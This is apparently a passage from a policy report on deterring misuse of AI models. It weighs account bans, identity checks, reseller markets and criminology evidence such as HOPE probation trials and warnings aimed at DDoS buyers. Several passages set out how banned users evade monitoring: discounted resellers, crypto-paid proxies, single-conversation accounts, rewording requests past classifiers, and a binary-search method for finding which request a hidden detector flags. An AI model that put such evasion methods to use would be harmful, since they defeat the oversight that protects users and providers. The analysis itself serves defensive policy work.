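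Someone who moves to a reseller therefore pays less than he did before the ban, so his re-entry cost in money is negative. If the provider later closes one of the reseller's accounts, the reseller bears the loss, and Qian reports that the suppliers can have a replacement running within hours. Chinese users with their own Claude accounts often complain of being suspended without warning, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*. A reseller gives them some protection against bans, and would do the same for a criminal.

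Resellers also make detection harder. The provider sees the reseller's account and location instead of the customer's, and one customer's requests may be spread over many accounts and mixed with other people's. This leaves little usable data for Brown and colleagues' method, which judges a user's whole history. A provider that finds and shuts down a reseller would increase both certainty and severity, at least until the customers find another reseller.

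Banned users may easily find a proxy service. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 of these services and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, which are designed to hold a steady value. Payments from wallets with suspected links to China rose above their normal level in the days after American companies released new models. Chainalysis, which sells software for tracing cryptocurrency, says it can't confirm the cause from its data. Still, the timing is consistent with buyers expecting access to new models within days.

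### What the discount hides

Resellers can charge so little partly because of fraud, including accounts paid for with stolen cards. They may also sell their customers' conversations as training data, and several Chinese developers say the real profit comes from these sales. Qian could not establish how common the practice is, but Anthropic later found that SenseTime had bought such records, which gives the claim some support.

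A reseller can also charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this that uses questions about obscure facts. The reseller's model is asked questions that the genuine model always answers the same way, even if wrongly, because a different model tends to make different mistakes. In trials with 16 known models, the test detected all 155 substitutions that could have saved a reseller money or trouble, and it never flagged a genuine model as a substitute.

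They then tested 28 offers of a named model across six resellers, and seven did not match the genuine model. Six of those seven were sold as Claude, while none of the six offers of GPT-5.4 failed. Seven resellers sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The lower-priced version failed at five of them, and the higher-priced version failed at one.

Earlier in the year, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had found even more failures. The researchers identified 17 resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers and examined three closely. Of the 24 model offers they checked, 11 failed an identity test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly when they used it directly, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four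 had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

The most recent audit is less conclusive. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Seven of the ten that undercut official prices gave noticeably different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so it is not statistically significant by the usual standard. When they repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 results had changed.

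Wu and colleagues also found that a reseller's listed price can understate what customers pay. For identical requests, five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. The researchers could compare the extra tokens with the account balance at only one reseller, and it had charged the customer for them. At $5 per million tokens, the official price that Fang and colleagues recorded for Claude Opus 4.6, an extra 60,000 tokens would add 30 cents to every request, however short.

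These defects make access through a reseller less useful to a misuser, but how much less depends on what he wants. A fraudster who needs a convincing letter can get it from a weaker model. A novice who wants help with a biological weapon needs the strongest model available and is also least able to tell when an answer is wrong. All three audits compared the reseller's answers with the genuine model's, which is harder for a banned user to do because he has lost direct access to that model.

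A banned user who turns to a reseller also can't be sure whether the model he gets will have the usual safeguards. Zhang and colleagues used standard tests to score how harmful the resellers' answers were, and the scores ranged from well below the official model's to nearly twice as high. Some of the substitutes may be more likely to help him than the model he was banned from.

A banned user who returns through a reseller also has to let the reseller read everything he sends. Some Chinese developers warn that resellers could use what they learn for fraud or blackmail, and a customer planning a crime has more to fear from that than a student does. This risk might deter some people, but nobody has measured how many.

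### What harder checks have done to prices

Thomas and colleagues estimated that phone verification raised the price of an account by a factor of ten to 100. But an unverified account cost less than a cent, so a verified one still cost well under a dollar, and the supply of abusive accounts continued.

The effect also wore off when Google stopped maintaining the barrier. Sellers found a source of free phone numbers, and the price of verified Google accounts fell by 30% to 40%. In January of the study's second year, Google blocked or restricted numbers from the phone companies that sellers had abused most, and the price returned to its earlier level. When Thomas and colleagues bought another 2,478 accounts in April, only 12% used numbers from the phone company that had supplied 80% of the earlier accounts. Some of the others used services the researchers had not seen before. Google had raised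 the price by about half from its lowest point, but sellers were still in business.

The Cambridge figures suggest that rules outside a platform's control can do more. A verification with a Japanese number costs about 60 times as much as one with a Russian number. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo identification rules. They think expensive numbers probably suppress abuse, although the index measures only prices. The difference helps a platform only if it requires a local number. A Facebook account registered in Russia can comment on an American election as easily as one registered in the United States, so a buyer can pay eight cents instead of 26.

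WhatsApp and Telegram display the user's phone number, so foreign accounts stand out. That may be why accounts there cost about ten times as much as on Instagram, and why their prices rose by an average of 15% and 12%, respectively, in the month before national elections. The researchers found no such rise on Facebook or Instagram. An AI provider could do the equivalent by tying each account to something that a buyer can't get more cheaply elsewhere.

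Governments have also begun to act against the sellers. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers stopped offering verifications with Russian numbers in September 2025, but those based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. In April 2025, Britain passed a law against "SIM farms", which hold thousands of SIM cards to supply such verifications.

Requiring an identity document is the most expensive barrier that AI providers have tried so far. Anthropic introduced its identity check in April 2026. Nobody has published a reliable price for getting round the check, but Qian cites Worldcoin, a project that gives people a digital identity based on an iris scan, as a precedent. Verified scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold on a black market for less than $30.

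If a verified AI account cost $30, it would be more than 100 times as expensive as a text message to an American number. Few improvements in detection could match that increase in cost. Yet under the earlier cost model, a user who needs 100 answers from a provider that catches 5% of his attempts would expect to pay only about $160 for replacement accounts. That might deter a teenager, but not a fraudster who expects to make $5,000.

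Reseller prices give no sign that the new check has made access scarce. Lenhard found discounts of more than 90% two months after Anthropic introduced it. This is weak evidence, since Anthropic asks only some users for identification and resellers have other ways to keep prices down, such as swapping in a different model. A better test would compare prices before and after the change, using an audit like Fang and colleagues' to check that the access is genuine.

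### Companies and lone novices

The documented cases mostly involve organisations, which neither bans on single accounts nor identity checks are likely to stop. According to Anthropic, MiniMax even set up its own reseller through a shell company. More detection is still worthwhile if it lets the provider link a whole pool of accounts and close them all quickly, or if it produces evidence that a court or government can use.

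Much less is known about people acting alone. They don't need a pool, and a few dollars may be enough. To be included, most of the 20 services that Wu and colleagues tested had to have a website in English, let any individual register, accept credit cards or PayPal, and require a minimum deposit of no more than $15. Some of these services may have permission to resell. Even so, a banned user who speaks English could apparently regain some form of access to a leading model for $15 or less.

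The Tumbler Ridge suspect simply opened a second ChatGPT account, and OpenAI failed to notice. Nothing suggests that she had special skills or help. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, a return this easy would add almost nothing to the time a novice needs to misuse the model.

Novices face obstacles besides price. They have to know that resellers exist, find one that works, and trust it with their card details and their plans. An organisation can assign this work to an employee and spread the effort over millions of requests. These obstacles may be enough to deter someone who was only half serious, but that is mostly a common-sense inference, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports what share of banned individuals return.

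A higher re-entry cost could still make the most difference for novices. Raising the price of an account from 26 cents to $30 would not matter to Alibaba and would be a nuisance to a professional fraudster, but it would force a lone amateur to deal with criminals to get back in, unless he had an easier route. Resellers currently provide one by selling access at a discount.

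## Whether misusers know the risk of being caught

Tyler ranked certainty of punishment above speed and severity in deterring people, but he meant certainty as they perceive it. An amateur who fears a ban may never look for a reseller, but better detection can't increase his fear unless he notices it, and he can't look up the provider's detection rate.

### Actual and perceived risk

The criminologist Gary Kleck and his colleagues interviewed 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties by telephone about how certain, severe and swift they thought punishment for crime was, and compared the answers with official statistics. They generally found no detectable link between people's beliefs and the actual levels of punishment where they lived.

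This is a problem for much of the research on deterrence, which compares punishment rates with crime rates and so assumes that people roughly know how much punishment there is. According to a later essay, *Objective Risks and Individual Perceptions of Those Risks*, more than 80% of the deterrence research in economics journals is of this type. If the assumption is wrong, a fall in crime after tougher enforcement needs some other explanation, such as incapacitation.

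The survey casts less doubt on the experiments with police patrols, because a thief can see an officer on the corner even if he can only guess at the county's arrest rate. *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* applies "coherent arbitrariness", an idea from behavioural economics, to the problem. People's first estimate of a quantity may be almost random, but they then adjust it sensibly. A user might have no idea whether a provider catches 2% or 40% of misuse and still react to a sign that the figure has gone up.

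Beliefs about arrest matched reality somewhat better in Lochner (2007), *Individual Perceptions of the Criminal Justice System*, which used two surveys that each followed the same people over time. Respondents gave higher estimates of the chance of arrest where official arrest rates were higher, but their estimates did not respond to information from random other people or to neighbourhood conditions. Young men learned mainly from their own experience. They lowered their estimates when they committed crimes without being arrested and raised them after an arrest.

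### What a ban teaches

A single arrest only slightly changes an offender's estimate of the risk of being caught. Anwar and Loughran (2011), in *Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence Among Serious Juvenile Offenders*, modelled how young offenders adjust their beliefs after each experience. Being arrested for one crime, compared with getting away with it, raised an offender's estimate by 6.3%. Someone who had put the risk at 20% would now put it at about 21% if that is a relative change, or about 26% if it means percentage points. Schubert and Mulvey, in *On Deterrence*, give a similar average of about 5% per arrest for the same group of offenders.

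A simple model shows how this kind of learning might work for AI misuse. Suppose that a user's initial belief carries as much weight as ten past requests, one of which led to a ban. After n harmful requests and k bans, he puts the risk of a ban at

(1 + k)/(10 + n)

A misuser who starts out thinking that a harmful request has a 10% chance of getting him caught lowers that estimate to 1% after getting away with 90 of them. A ban on the next request raises it only to about 2%, whereas a ban on his first would have raised it to 18%. In this model, a ban raises his estimate far more if it comes early than if it comes after months of success.

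The user also counts only the detections he can see. If the provider noticed 30 of those 90 requests but kept quiet while it gathered evidence, he still remembers 90 successes. Waiting may help the provider find his other accounts, but in the meantime he grows more confident that he won't be caught.

Some research found that people who had been punished thought punishment less likely than other people did. *Can punishment encourage offending?*, by Greg Pogarsky and Alex Piquero, examines two explanations. One is selection, meaning that the police mostly catch the most committed offenders, who thought the risk was low to begin with and still think so after an arrest. The other is "resetting", a form of the gambler's fallacy. Just as a roulette player may think red is unlikely to come up again because it just did, an offender may think he would have to be very unlucky to get caught twice. An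 early test could not confirm either explanation.

Resetting may affect some people, but it is probably not the usual response, because Lochner followed the same people over time and found that arrests raised their estimates of the risk of being caught. A spammer who opens a new account on the day of his ban may think his bad luck is behind him, or he may never have worried about bans. The provider would see the same behaviour in either case.

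Lawrence Sherman, who helped run the Minneapolis experiment, reviewed police crackdowns and found that many reduced crime at first, but the effect often faded, sometimes while the crackdown was still going on. In some places crime stayed lower for a while after the police had left. He suggested short crackdowns that move unpredictably from one target to another. An AI provider could similarly move its human reviewers between fraud, malware and propaganda without announcing the schedule.

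### Warnings to computer intruders

In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), Maimon, Sobesto and Cukier tested whether a warning banner changed what hackers did after breaking into computers set up as targets. The first experiment used 86 computers, and the second used 502 and recorded 3,768 break-ins. The banner significantly shortened intruders' visits, but it didn't make them leave at once or break in less often. It shortened repeat visits less on computers with a lot of bandwidth.

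A later experiment measured what intruders did once inside. The banner had no statistically significant effect on whether they looked around the system or changed file permissions, according to *David Maimon*, a summary of the research from the Crime and Justice Research Alliance.

Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, note the common criticism that such experiments can't distinguish people from bots. A banner won't deter a program that breaks into computers automatically. A warning may likewise have no effect when a script sends the requests to an AI model, unless the script's author checks the replies. Moneva and Leukfeldt also cite an experiment on ordinary internet users in which some warnings halved visits to a website offering barely legal pornography.

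Criminologists use the term restrictive deterrence for cases where an offender carries on but offends less often or less seriously. Shorter break-ins are a clear gain for a computer's owner, but a similar reaction could be a problem for an AI provider. The malware developer in OpenAI's ScopeCreep case kept his visits short by using each account for a single conversation. If warnings persuade more misusers to work like that, the monitor will have less evidence about each account, so the perceived certainty of being caught will rise while the actual certainty falls.

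### Police adverts and fake websites

Many people who buy denial-of-service attacks are young gamers with little technical skill, so they may resemble AI misusers who are just starting out. The attacks flood a website or a rival player's connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as "booters" sell them for about $10 to $20 a month. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts warning young people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal.

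In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) used decoy servers, which attackers unknowingly included in their floods of traffic, to count attacks. During 2017, the upward trend in attacks had a slope of 3.2 for British targets and 5.3 for American ones. While the adverts ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British slope fell to −0.1. Attacks on British targets began to rise again a few months after the campaign ended. In the campaign's first month, the adverts appeared about 12,700 times and received 517 clicks, so most people who saw the warning didn't open the page it linked to.

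Collier and colleagues doubt that the adverts made people more afraid of getting caught. Booter users had told one another that the attacks were harmless and effectively legal, and the adverts contradicted this. An AI provider could likewise correct users who don't know that something is forbidden, but someone who asks a model to imitate a bank's emails already knows that fraud is a crime.

Later campaigns were less successful. Moneva and Leukfeldt evaluated seven that ran in six European countries in 2021 and 2022, comparing each country with similar ones that had no adverts. Five campaigns had no statistically significant effect on the number of attacks. Attacks fell by 36.1% during the Portuguese campaign and rose by 29.6% during the second of the two Dutch campaigns.

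The British result may have been due to chance, but other explanations are possible. The NCA was also visiting suspected offenders at home, which may have worked better than the adverts. All the British adverts carried deterrent messages, while some of the later ones appealed to gamers' consideration for their friends. The method could also have missed a real effect, because attackers often live in a different country from their targets. In records from one booter, only 48.1% of the attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands.

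The NCA then tried to make buyers suspicious of the booters themselves by setting up fake ones that showed a warning to anyone who registered. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, counted 7,001 visits to these sites in two months around December 2022, when police in several countries were also seizing real booters. The agency later announced the operation and said it had collected data on everyone who registered (The Record, *UK National Crime Agency reveals it ran fake DDoS-for-hire sites*). In 2024, it reported taking over a real booter and telling its users that it had their data too (*NCA infiltrates world's most prolific DDoS-for-hire service*).

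Offenders seem to have noticed the police action. Vu and colleagues studied 1,704 posts about booters and police action on Hack Forums, a large hacking forum. Five years earlier, users had mostly talked about how unskilled the British police were. Now some were afraid of arrest, and fewer claimed that booters were legal or that the police ignored them. But attacks stayed below their usual level for only about six weeks, and the seizures could explain that drop without any change in beliefs. Few posts expressed fear, and people who post on hacking forums may not be typical customers. Still, this is rare direct evidence that enforcement changed what offenders said about the risk.

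### Suspension warnings on Twitter

Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Short of Suspension*, tested warnings about losing an account, the penalty that AI providers use most. In the summer of 2020 they identified 27 users whom Twitter had just suspended, probably for hate speech, and selected 4,327 of those users' followers who had each used hateful terms in at least 3% of their recent tweets. A randomly chosen control group received nothing. The others each received one of six public messages warning that an account they followed had been suspended and that theirs could be next. The messages came from accounts with only about 100 followers.

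Over the next week, the warnings reduced the share of tweets with hateful language by 0.7 percentage points from an average of about 7%, a fall of roughly 10%. The researchers found no effect over four weeks.

The six messages emphasised what the user would lose by being suspended, the credibility of the threat or the legitimacy of the warning, each in a stronger and a weaker version. The stronger appeal to legitimacy seemed to work best, with a reduction of perhaps 15% to 20%. Neither message about loss had an effect distinguishable from zero. The differences between the messages were too small to show which approach works best, so these results are not good evidence against severity.

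Fear of suspension may explain none of the improvement. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the messages may simply have made people think about their language. Twitter had earlier asked people to reconsider potentially offensive replies before posting them, without warning them about suspended accounts, and about a third reviewed the reply or didn't send it. Asking people to reflect may work when they have written an insult in anger and might regret it a minute later, but it is unlikely to stop someone who has spent a week building malware.

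None of the warnings made people more hateful on average. A warning from Twitter might be taken more seriously than one from a stranger, but it might also provoke more resentment. The same uncertainty applies to warnings from an AI provider.

### What to reveal and what to hide

AI providers make their monitoring visible mainly by publishing reports on misuse they have stopped and by showing notices to users whose requests trigger a safeguard. The reports are probably the weaker deterrent, because Lochner found that people don't react to information from random other people. A small-time spammer who hears that OpenAI banned a Russian propaganda network may not think the ban is relevant to him. The Twitter warnings at least named an account the user had chosen to follow. A notice during a conversation, like the ones in Fable and Codex, reaches the misuser within moments of his request.

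A notice shows a misuser which request the software detected, so he can reword it until the notice stops appearing. If the provider instead says nothing and closes the account a few days later, he has to work out what the software detected.

Suppose a banned user had asked 16 questions, one of which always leads to a ban. He can ask eight of them from a new account and wait to see whether the provider bans it. If it does, the question is among those eight; otherwise, it is among the other eight. By halving the list each time, he can find the question in four tests and lose at most four accounts. If accounts cost $10 each, he would lose at most $40, so secrecy would mainly slow him down. At $1,000 each, he could lose $4,000. Secrecy about detectors therefore protects them better when accounts are hard to replace.

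Inconsistent enforcement would slow him down further. If the incriminating question led to a ban only half the time, an account that survived would prove little. He would have to repeat a test five times without a ban to be about 97% sure that the question wasn't in that group, so the search could take up to 20 tests instead of four. A provider won't want to ignore half of the misuse it detects, but it could vary the delay before each ban so that he never knows how long to wait.

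A provider can get some of the benefit of both publicity and secrecy by announcing that it monitors for misuse without revealing how. It can name the kinds of misuse it looks for and say that it bans people for them, but keep secret which signals its classifiers use and how many flags lead to a ban. The NCA did something similar when it announced that it was running some fake booters, which gave customers reason to be suspicious of any booter they found.

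Research on young offenders gives this approach some support. According to Loughran, Brame and colleagues' *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*, the Pathways to Desistance study followed more than 1,300 serious juvenile offenders for seven years after their convictions. For crimes that bring in money, such as robbery and drug dealing, the perceived risk of being caught deterred offenders more strongly if they thought it was fairly low but were unsure of it. The Chronicle of Social Change's *Deterrence Research is a Selling Point for Juvenile Justice Community Programs* reports that the researchers saw this as a reason to randomise police patrols, which wouldn't necessarily require more officers. It is unknown whether the same holds for people who misuse software.

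The announcement also has to be roughly true. If a provider really caught one in ten harmful requests and banned the senders, a user would have about a 0.5% chance (0.9^50) of making 50 of them without consequences. A user who does so after the provider has announced that rate will probably decide that it was bluffing, and may tell others. Delaying bans by weeks would keep users unsure for longer, but a provider can't deter experienced users for long by claiming detection it doesn't have.

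Secrecy also prevents independent researchers from checking whether the monitoring works. A provider can hire outside testers and require them to keep the details confidential, but the public then has to trust the provider's account of the results.

### What AI misusers believe

No published study appears to have measured how likely AI misusers think they are to be caught. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) comes fairly close, examining how cybercriminals use AI through a collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages from the cybercrime underground. It found that most of those who had adopted AI used mainstream products instead of tools built for crime. It also found encouraging evidence that the products' guardrails limit new kinds of harm. These findings don't show whether users fear a ban. Researchers could search the same collection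 for what hackers say about losing AI accounts, much as Vu and colleagues did for booters.

Ordinary users seem suspicious of AI companies without knowing much about what they do. In a survey reported in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), participants generally disagreed that their chatbot conversations would remain private. The women studied in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, and were often unaware of or mistaken about what happened to their data. Only two, both with technical backgrounds, worried about sharing personal details regardless of the subject. Neither study was about misusers, and someone who assumes a company keeps their messages may still not expect it to close their account.

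Some misusers clearly expect to lose accounts. The ScopeCreep developer and Alibaba's operators planned around that risk, so convincing such people that it was even higher might only make them more careful. Beginners may be easier to frighten, but that is a guess.

A provider could test this by copying the Twitter experiment. It could warn a random half of the users who receive a first minor flag that it has noticed, then compare their later behaviour with that of the other half. The provider would need good account linking, because in a count of later flags, a user who had moved to a second account would look the same as one who had stopped.

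## Whether swift, certain and mild penalties work

A warning is easier to believe if a penalty reliably follows the next offence. Since 2004, many American courts have run programmes based on this idea, which supporters call "swift, certain and fair" enforcement. The courts test offenders often and respond to each violation within days, but the penalty may be only a night or two in jail. An AI provider could similarly use automatic penalties that escalate from a warning to a short suspension and then a ban. If such programmes work, certainty and speed can substitute for much of the severity that mild penalties lack. The first results from the courts were very strong, but two later trials failed to reproduce them.

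### How concentrating enforcement could tip a group

Much of the theory comes from the public policy scholar Mark Kleiman, who argued that when an enforcer can punish only so many people at once, each person's best choice depends on what the others do. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, his 2009 post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, compares two classrooms. In a quiet one, the teacher can deal with the first spitball immediately, so the children learn not to throw them. In an unruly one, she is busy breaking up a fight, so the children learn that they can get away with throwing them. The same teacher and children could settle into either pattern.

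Kleiman then gives an example in which Al and Bob can each obey a rule, which costs $10, or break it and risk a $15 penalty. The enforcer can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule, each has a 50% chance of punishment and an expected penalty of $7.50, which is less than the cost of obeying, so both break it. Now suppose the enforcer announces that it will punish Al if both break the rule. Al is then certain to be punished if he breaks it, so he obeys. Bob would be the only offender and just as certain to be punished, so he obeys too. The enforcer punishes nobody and needs no extra capacity.

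Kleiman calls the practical version "dynamic concentration". The enforcer focuses on a few offenders until they behave, then uses the time this frees up to take on more. He and Beau Kilmer of the RAND Corporation argue in *The Dynamics of Deterrence* that this can require less punishment than random enforcement, especially after warnings, according to the abstract on the blog Computational Legal Studies. Their argument assumes offenders are sufficiently deterrable.

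An AI provider's software can close any number of accounts, so human review is the scarce resource. If Kleiman's argument applies here, reviewers should concentrate on one group, such as people who write phishing emails, until its violations fall before adding another. That conflicts with Sherman's advice to keep crackdowns short and unpredictable.

The example also shows why bans may not work like Kleiman's penalties. A mild penalty still has to outweigh the gain from an offence. If the penalty were $8, Al and Bob would both break the rule even if punishment were certain. The enforcer also has to recognise Al. If he could return as a stranger for a couple of dollars, the enforcer couldn't keep him at the head of the queue.

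### The HOPE trial in Honolulu

Probation lets an offender live at home under supervision, but a judge can send them to prison if they break the rules. In Honolulu, one officer often supervised more than 180 people. Violations piled up until the officer asked a judge to revoke probation, which could mean years in prison. In 2004, Judge Steven Alm started Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE) with 34 high-risk probationers.

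A HOPE judge first warns probationers in open court that every violation will mean jail. Each probationer is assigned a colour and phones a hotline every morning (Hawken, Kulick and colleagues, 2016, *HOPE II*). Those whose colour comes up must report for a drug test by 2 pm. New participants have six random tests a month, whereas people on ordinary probation have about one, on a date they know in advance. Someone who fails a test usually spends a few days in jail and then returns to the programme.

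*Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) describes how the court managed to punish violations so consistently. Officers reported each violation on a two-page form instead of writing a long history of misconduct. Most hearings took place within 72 hours, and the average hearing lasted less than seven minutes. The programme also grew slowly, reaching about 1,500 people over four years, because the court could punish every offender as promised only while few people offended.

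In 2007, researchers randomly assigned 493 probationers, two thirds to HOPE and the rest to ordinary probation. Bulman (2010) reports the results after one year.

| Outcome | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| Missed appointments | 9% | 23% |
| Positive drug tests | 13% | 46% |
| New arrests | 21% | 47% |
| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% |
| Average sentence to custody | 138 days | 267 days |

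Longer first jail stays seemed to reduce drug use no more than shorter ones. Judges initially gave sentences of different lengths, but became more consistent after learning this. This is some of the most direct evidence that extra severity can fail to add deterrence when punishment is likely and quick. However, most participants violated the rules once or not at all, so the result is weak evidence about whether tougher penalties would work on persistent violators.

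Hawken, Kulick and colleagues followed the same people for 76 months and found smaller differences. The HOPE group averaged 0.91 new criminal charges per person, compared with 1.12 in the control group. If the programme had no effect, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Drug charges accounted for most of the gap (0.12 against 0.27), while property charges were nearly the same (0.34 against 0.36).

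The difference in imprisonment was more lasting, with 13% of the HOPE group returning to prison against 27% of the control group. The court had moved 35% of the control group into HOPE during those years, so the comparison may understate the programme's effect. But some of the difference probably reflects how courts responded to violations. A HOPE judge could order a few days in jail, while an ordinary probation officer could either work with the offender informally or ask the court to revoke probation.

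Probationers surveyed about HOPE thought they were almost certain to be punished if they broke the rules, but only about 65% of recorded violations led to a sanction. Only 38 of a possible 387 probationers responded, so their belief may not have been typical. Still, it suggests that a clear warning and frequent tests can make enforcement seem more reliable than it is.

### Trials outside Hawaii

By January 2015, 28 states had HOPE or similar programmes, according to the website Straight Talk on Evidence, which argues that the states may have acted too soon. The US government had funded a larger trial, which randomly assigned 1,504 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to HOPE or ordinary probation. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018) reports that 40% of the HOPE group and 44% of the control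 group were arrested again. Courts convicted 28% of the HOPE group and 26% of the control group of a new offence, and revoked the probation of 25% and 22% respectively. The researchers concluded that HOPE had not reduced reoffending.

Revocations rose significantly at the Arkansas and Oregon sites, according to the National Institute of Justice's *A Hopeful Approach* (2017). *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2016) warns that these revocations and the cost of extra testing could cancel out the savings that had made HOPE attractive. HOPE did improve some behaviour. For example, 30% of the HOPE group missed a visit to their probation officer, compared with 44% of the others.

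Delaware tested a more elaborate ladder, called Decide Your Time, on 400 chronic drug users. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's site for rating programmes, describes the steps:

1. Participants had random urine tests about once a week. Three clean months earned them a move to monthly reporting.
2. A positive test or missed appointment meant four days in a detention centre, compulsory treatment sessions on Saturday mornings and two scheduled tests a week.
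3. A further failure added a 6 pm curfew.
4. The next meant five more days in detention, followed by a return to the curfew.
5. Another failure ended participation and sent the offender before a judge.

Participants in the second or third step returned to the first after thirty clean days. After 18 months, the programme had made no statistically significant difference to arrests, drug use or successful completion of probation, so a carefully designed set of steps isn't enough by itself.

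### Breath tests twice a day

South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety programme had better results with drinkers. Participants, most of them enrolled for drunk driving, took a breath test every morning and evening or wore a bracelet that monitored them continuously. Anyone who failed or skipped a test was supposed to go straight to jail, typically for a day or two. Kilmer, Nicosia and colleagues report in *Efficacy of Frequent Monitoring With Swift, Certain, and Modest Sanctions for Violations* that more than 17,000 people took part between 2005 and 2010, in a state of about 825,000. Participants passed 99.3% of roughly 3.7 million breath tests.

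Participants could drink and still pass their tests, so the pass rate doesn't show that they stopped drinking. A 160-pound man who has five drinks in two hours will probably test at zero eight hours later, so he could drink straight after his evening test and pass in the morning. Kilmer and colleagues therefore compared arrests in counties that had and hadn't adopted the programme. Repeat drunk-driving arrests fell by 12% and domestic violence arrests by 9%. They found no clear reduction in traffic crashes overall.

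First-time drunk-driving arrests didn't fall either. The programme seems to have changed the behaviour of people under supervision without deterring other drivers. An AI provider's escalating penalties might likewise affect users after their first violation but do little to deter those who haven't yet broken the rules.

County figures average the effect over many people who never took part. In *Evidence from an Individual-Level Analysis of 24/7 Sobriety* (2020), Kilmer and Gregory Midgette estimated the effect on participants. The people judges send to the programme may differ from those they don't, so the researchers used its availability in the county of arrest to help isolate its effect. Among people arrested for a second or third drunk-driving offence, participation lowered the chance of rearrest or revocation within a year by 13.7 percentage points, or 49%, which implies a fall from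 about 28% to 14%.

The estimates for later years were less precise. For third offences, the reductions were 52% after one year, 38% after two and 33% after three, according to a summary by the policy research association APPAM. *Association of an Alcohol Abstinence Program With Mortality* (2023) suggests that participation also cut the risk of death during the study period by about half.

### Why the results differ

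Test frequency is one possible reason for the different results. Suppose a drug shows up in urine for three days. With six random tests in a 30-day month, the chance of detecting a single use is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With one random test a week, it is about 37%. On ordinary probation, a user who knows the date of his monthly test can abstain for a few days before it. Frequency may help explain why 24/7 did better than Delaware, but it can't explain why HOPE failed in four places that copied its model closely.

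Another possibility is that these programmes mainly change the behaviour they test for. Stopping drinking is enough to prevent drunk driving, but someone who stops using methamphetamine can still steal cars. HOPE's long-term results fit this explanation, since drug charges fell much more than property charges. A provider that penalises users for requesting malware might therefore get fewer of those requests without reducing the number of phishing letters.

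Hawaii may also have had unusually capable staff. All its probation officers had master's degrees in social work, and HOPE relied on close cooperation between courts, police, jails and treatment centres. But Judge Alm's personal leadership probably does not explain the original result, because probationers assigned to other judges did about as well. Evaluators also rated implementation at the four later sites as very good to excellent.

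In Honolulu, HOPE participants were about eight times as likely as people on ordinary probation to receive a sanction for each of their first five recorded violations. HOPE changes less where ordinary probation is already stricter. By the same reasoning, a provider that now ignores most minor violations has more to gain from a penalty ladder than one that already responds to them.

A further explanation, suggested by the National Institute of Justice, is that some of the four later sites limited how long an offender could spend in custody after a revocation, which may have made the final threat weaker than in Hawaii. HOPE's mild penalties were always backed by the threat of a prison sentence. If that threat helped, the programme's success is not evidence that mild penalties would work alone.

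Study design may explain some of the remaining difference in results. The favourable estimates for 24/7 come from comparisons between counties, while the negative results come from randomised trials. Random assignment rules out many hidden differences between the groups. But HOPE's original trial was also randomised and its results were favourable, so design can't explain everything.

Supporters dispute that the replication failed. In *Still HOPEful* (2020), Keith Humphreys and Kilmer point out that the four-site researchers' main article left out substance use, which they had listed as an outcome in advance and which improved significantly. They also argue that some results varied with how well each site ran the programme. Kilmer helped develop the theory, so he is not neutral, but the National Institute of Justice also reports favourable effects on drug use after six and 12 months. This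 supports the view that frequent testing changes the tested behaviour, but not the original claim that HOPE halves arrests.

Even a real improvement may depend on continued supervision. Hawken, Kulick and colleagues describe a study in which parolees spent six months under HOPE-style testing and then returned to ordinary supervision. The early results resembled Hawaii's, but the difference had disappeared by 18 months.

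### How an AI service compares

HOPE and 24/7 had five advantages: the offender's identity was known, tests were frequent, punishable violations were clearly defined, responses were quick and leaving the program was hard. An AI service matches or exceeds the two programs on some of these but falls well short on others.

A court knows a probationer's name and can send police to find him, whereas an AI provider may know only a user's email address, phone number and payment card. More importantly, a drug test, or a breath test like those in the 24/7 Sobriety program, detects use wherever the person bought the drugs or alcohol, but a provider sees only what a user does on its own service. If he moves his malware project to another company's model, his record with the first provider will show no further misuse.

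A provider can test far more often than any court, because its software can check every request. But someone misusing the model can reword a request to get past a classifier, so frequent testing makes up for only some of the test's weaknesses.

It is often unclear whether a request to an AI model breaks the rules. A breath test gives a number, and HOPE could run a second drug test if someone denied using drugs, but no test can settle whether a dual-use request was meant to do harm. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, an honest programmer who sends 50 a day will trigger it about once every 20 days. A provider that penalised every flag would soon suspend its best customers and would need to offer them an appeal. A more practical system of escalating penalties would require stronger evidence for each step, or apply only to clear violations such as bulk spam.

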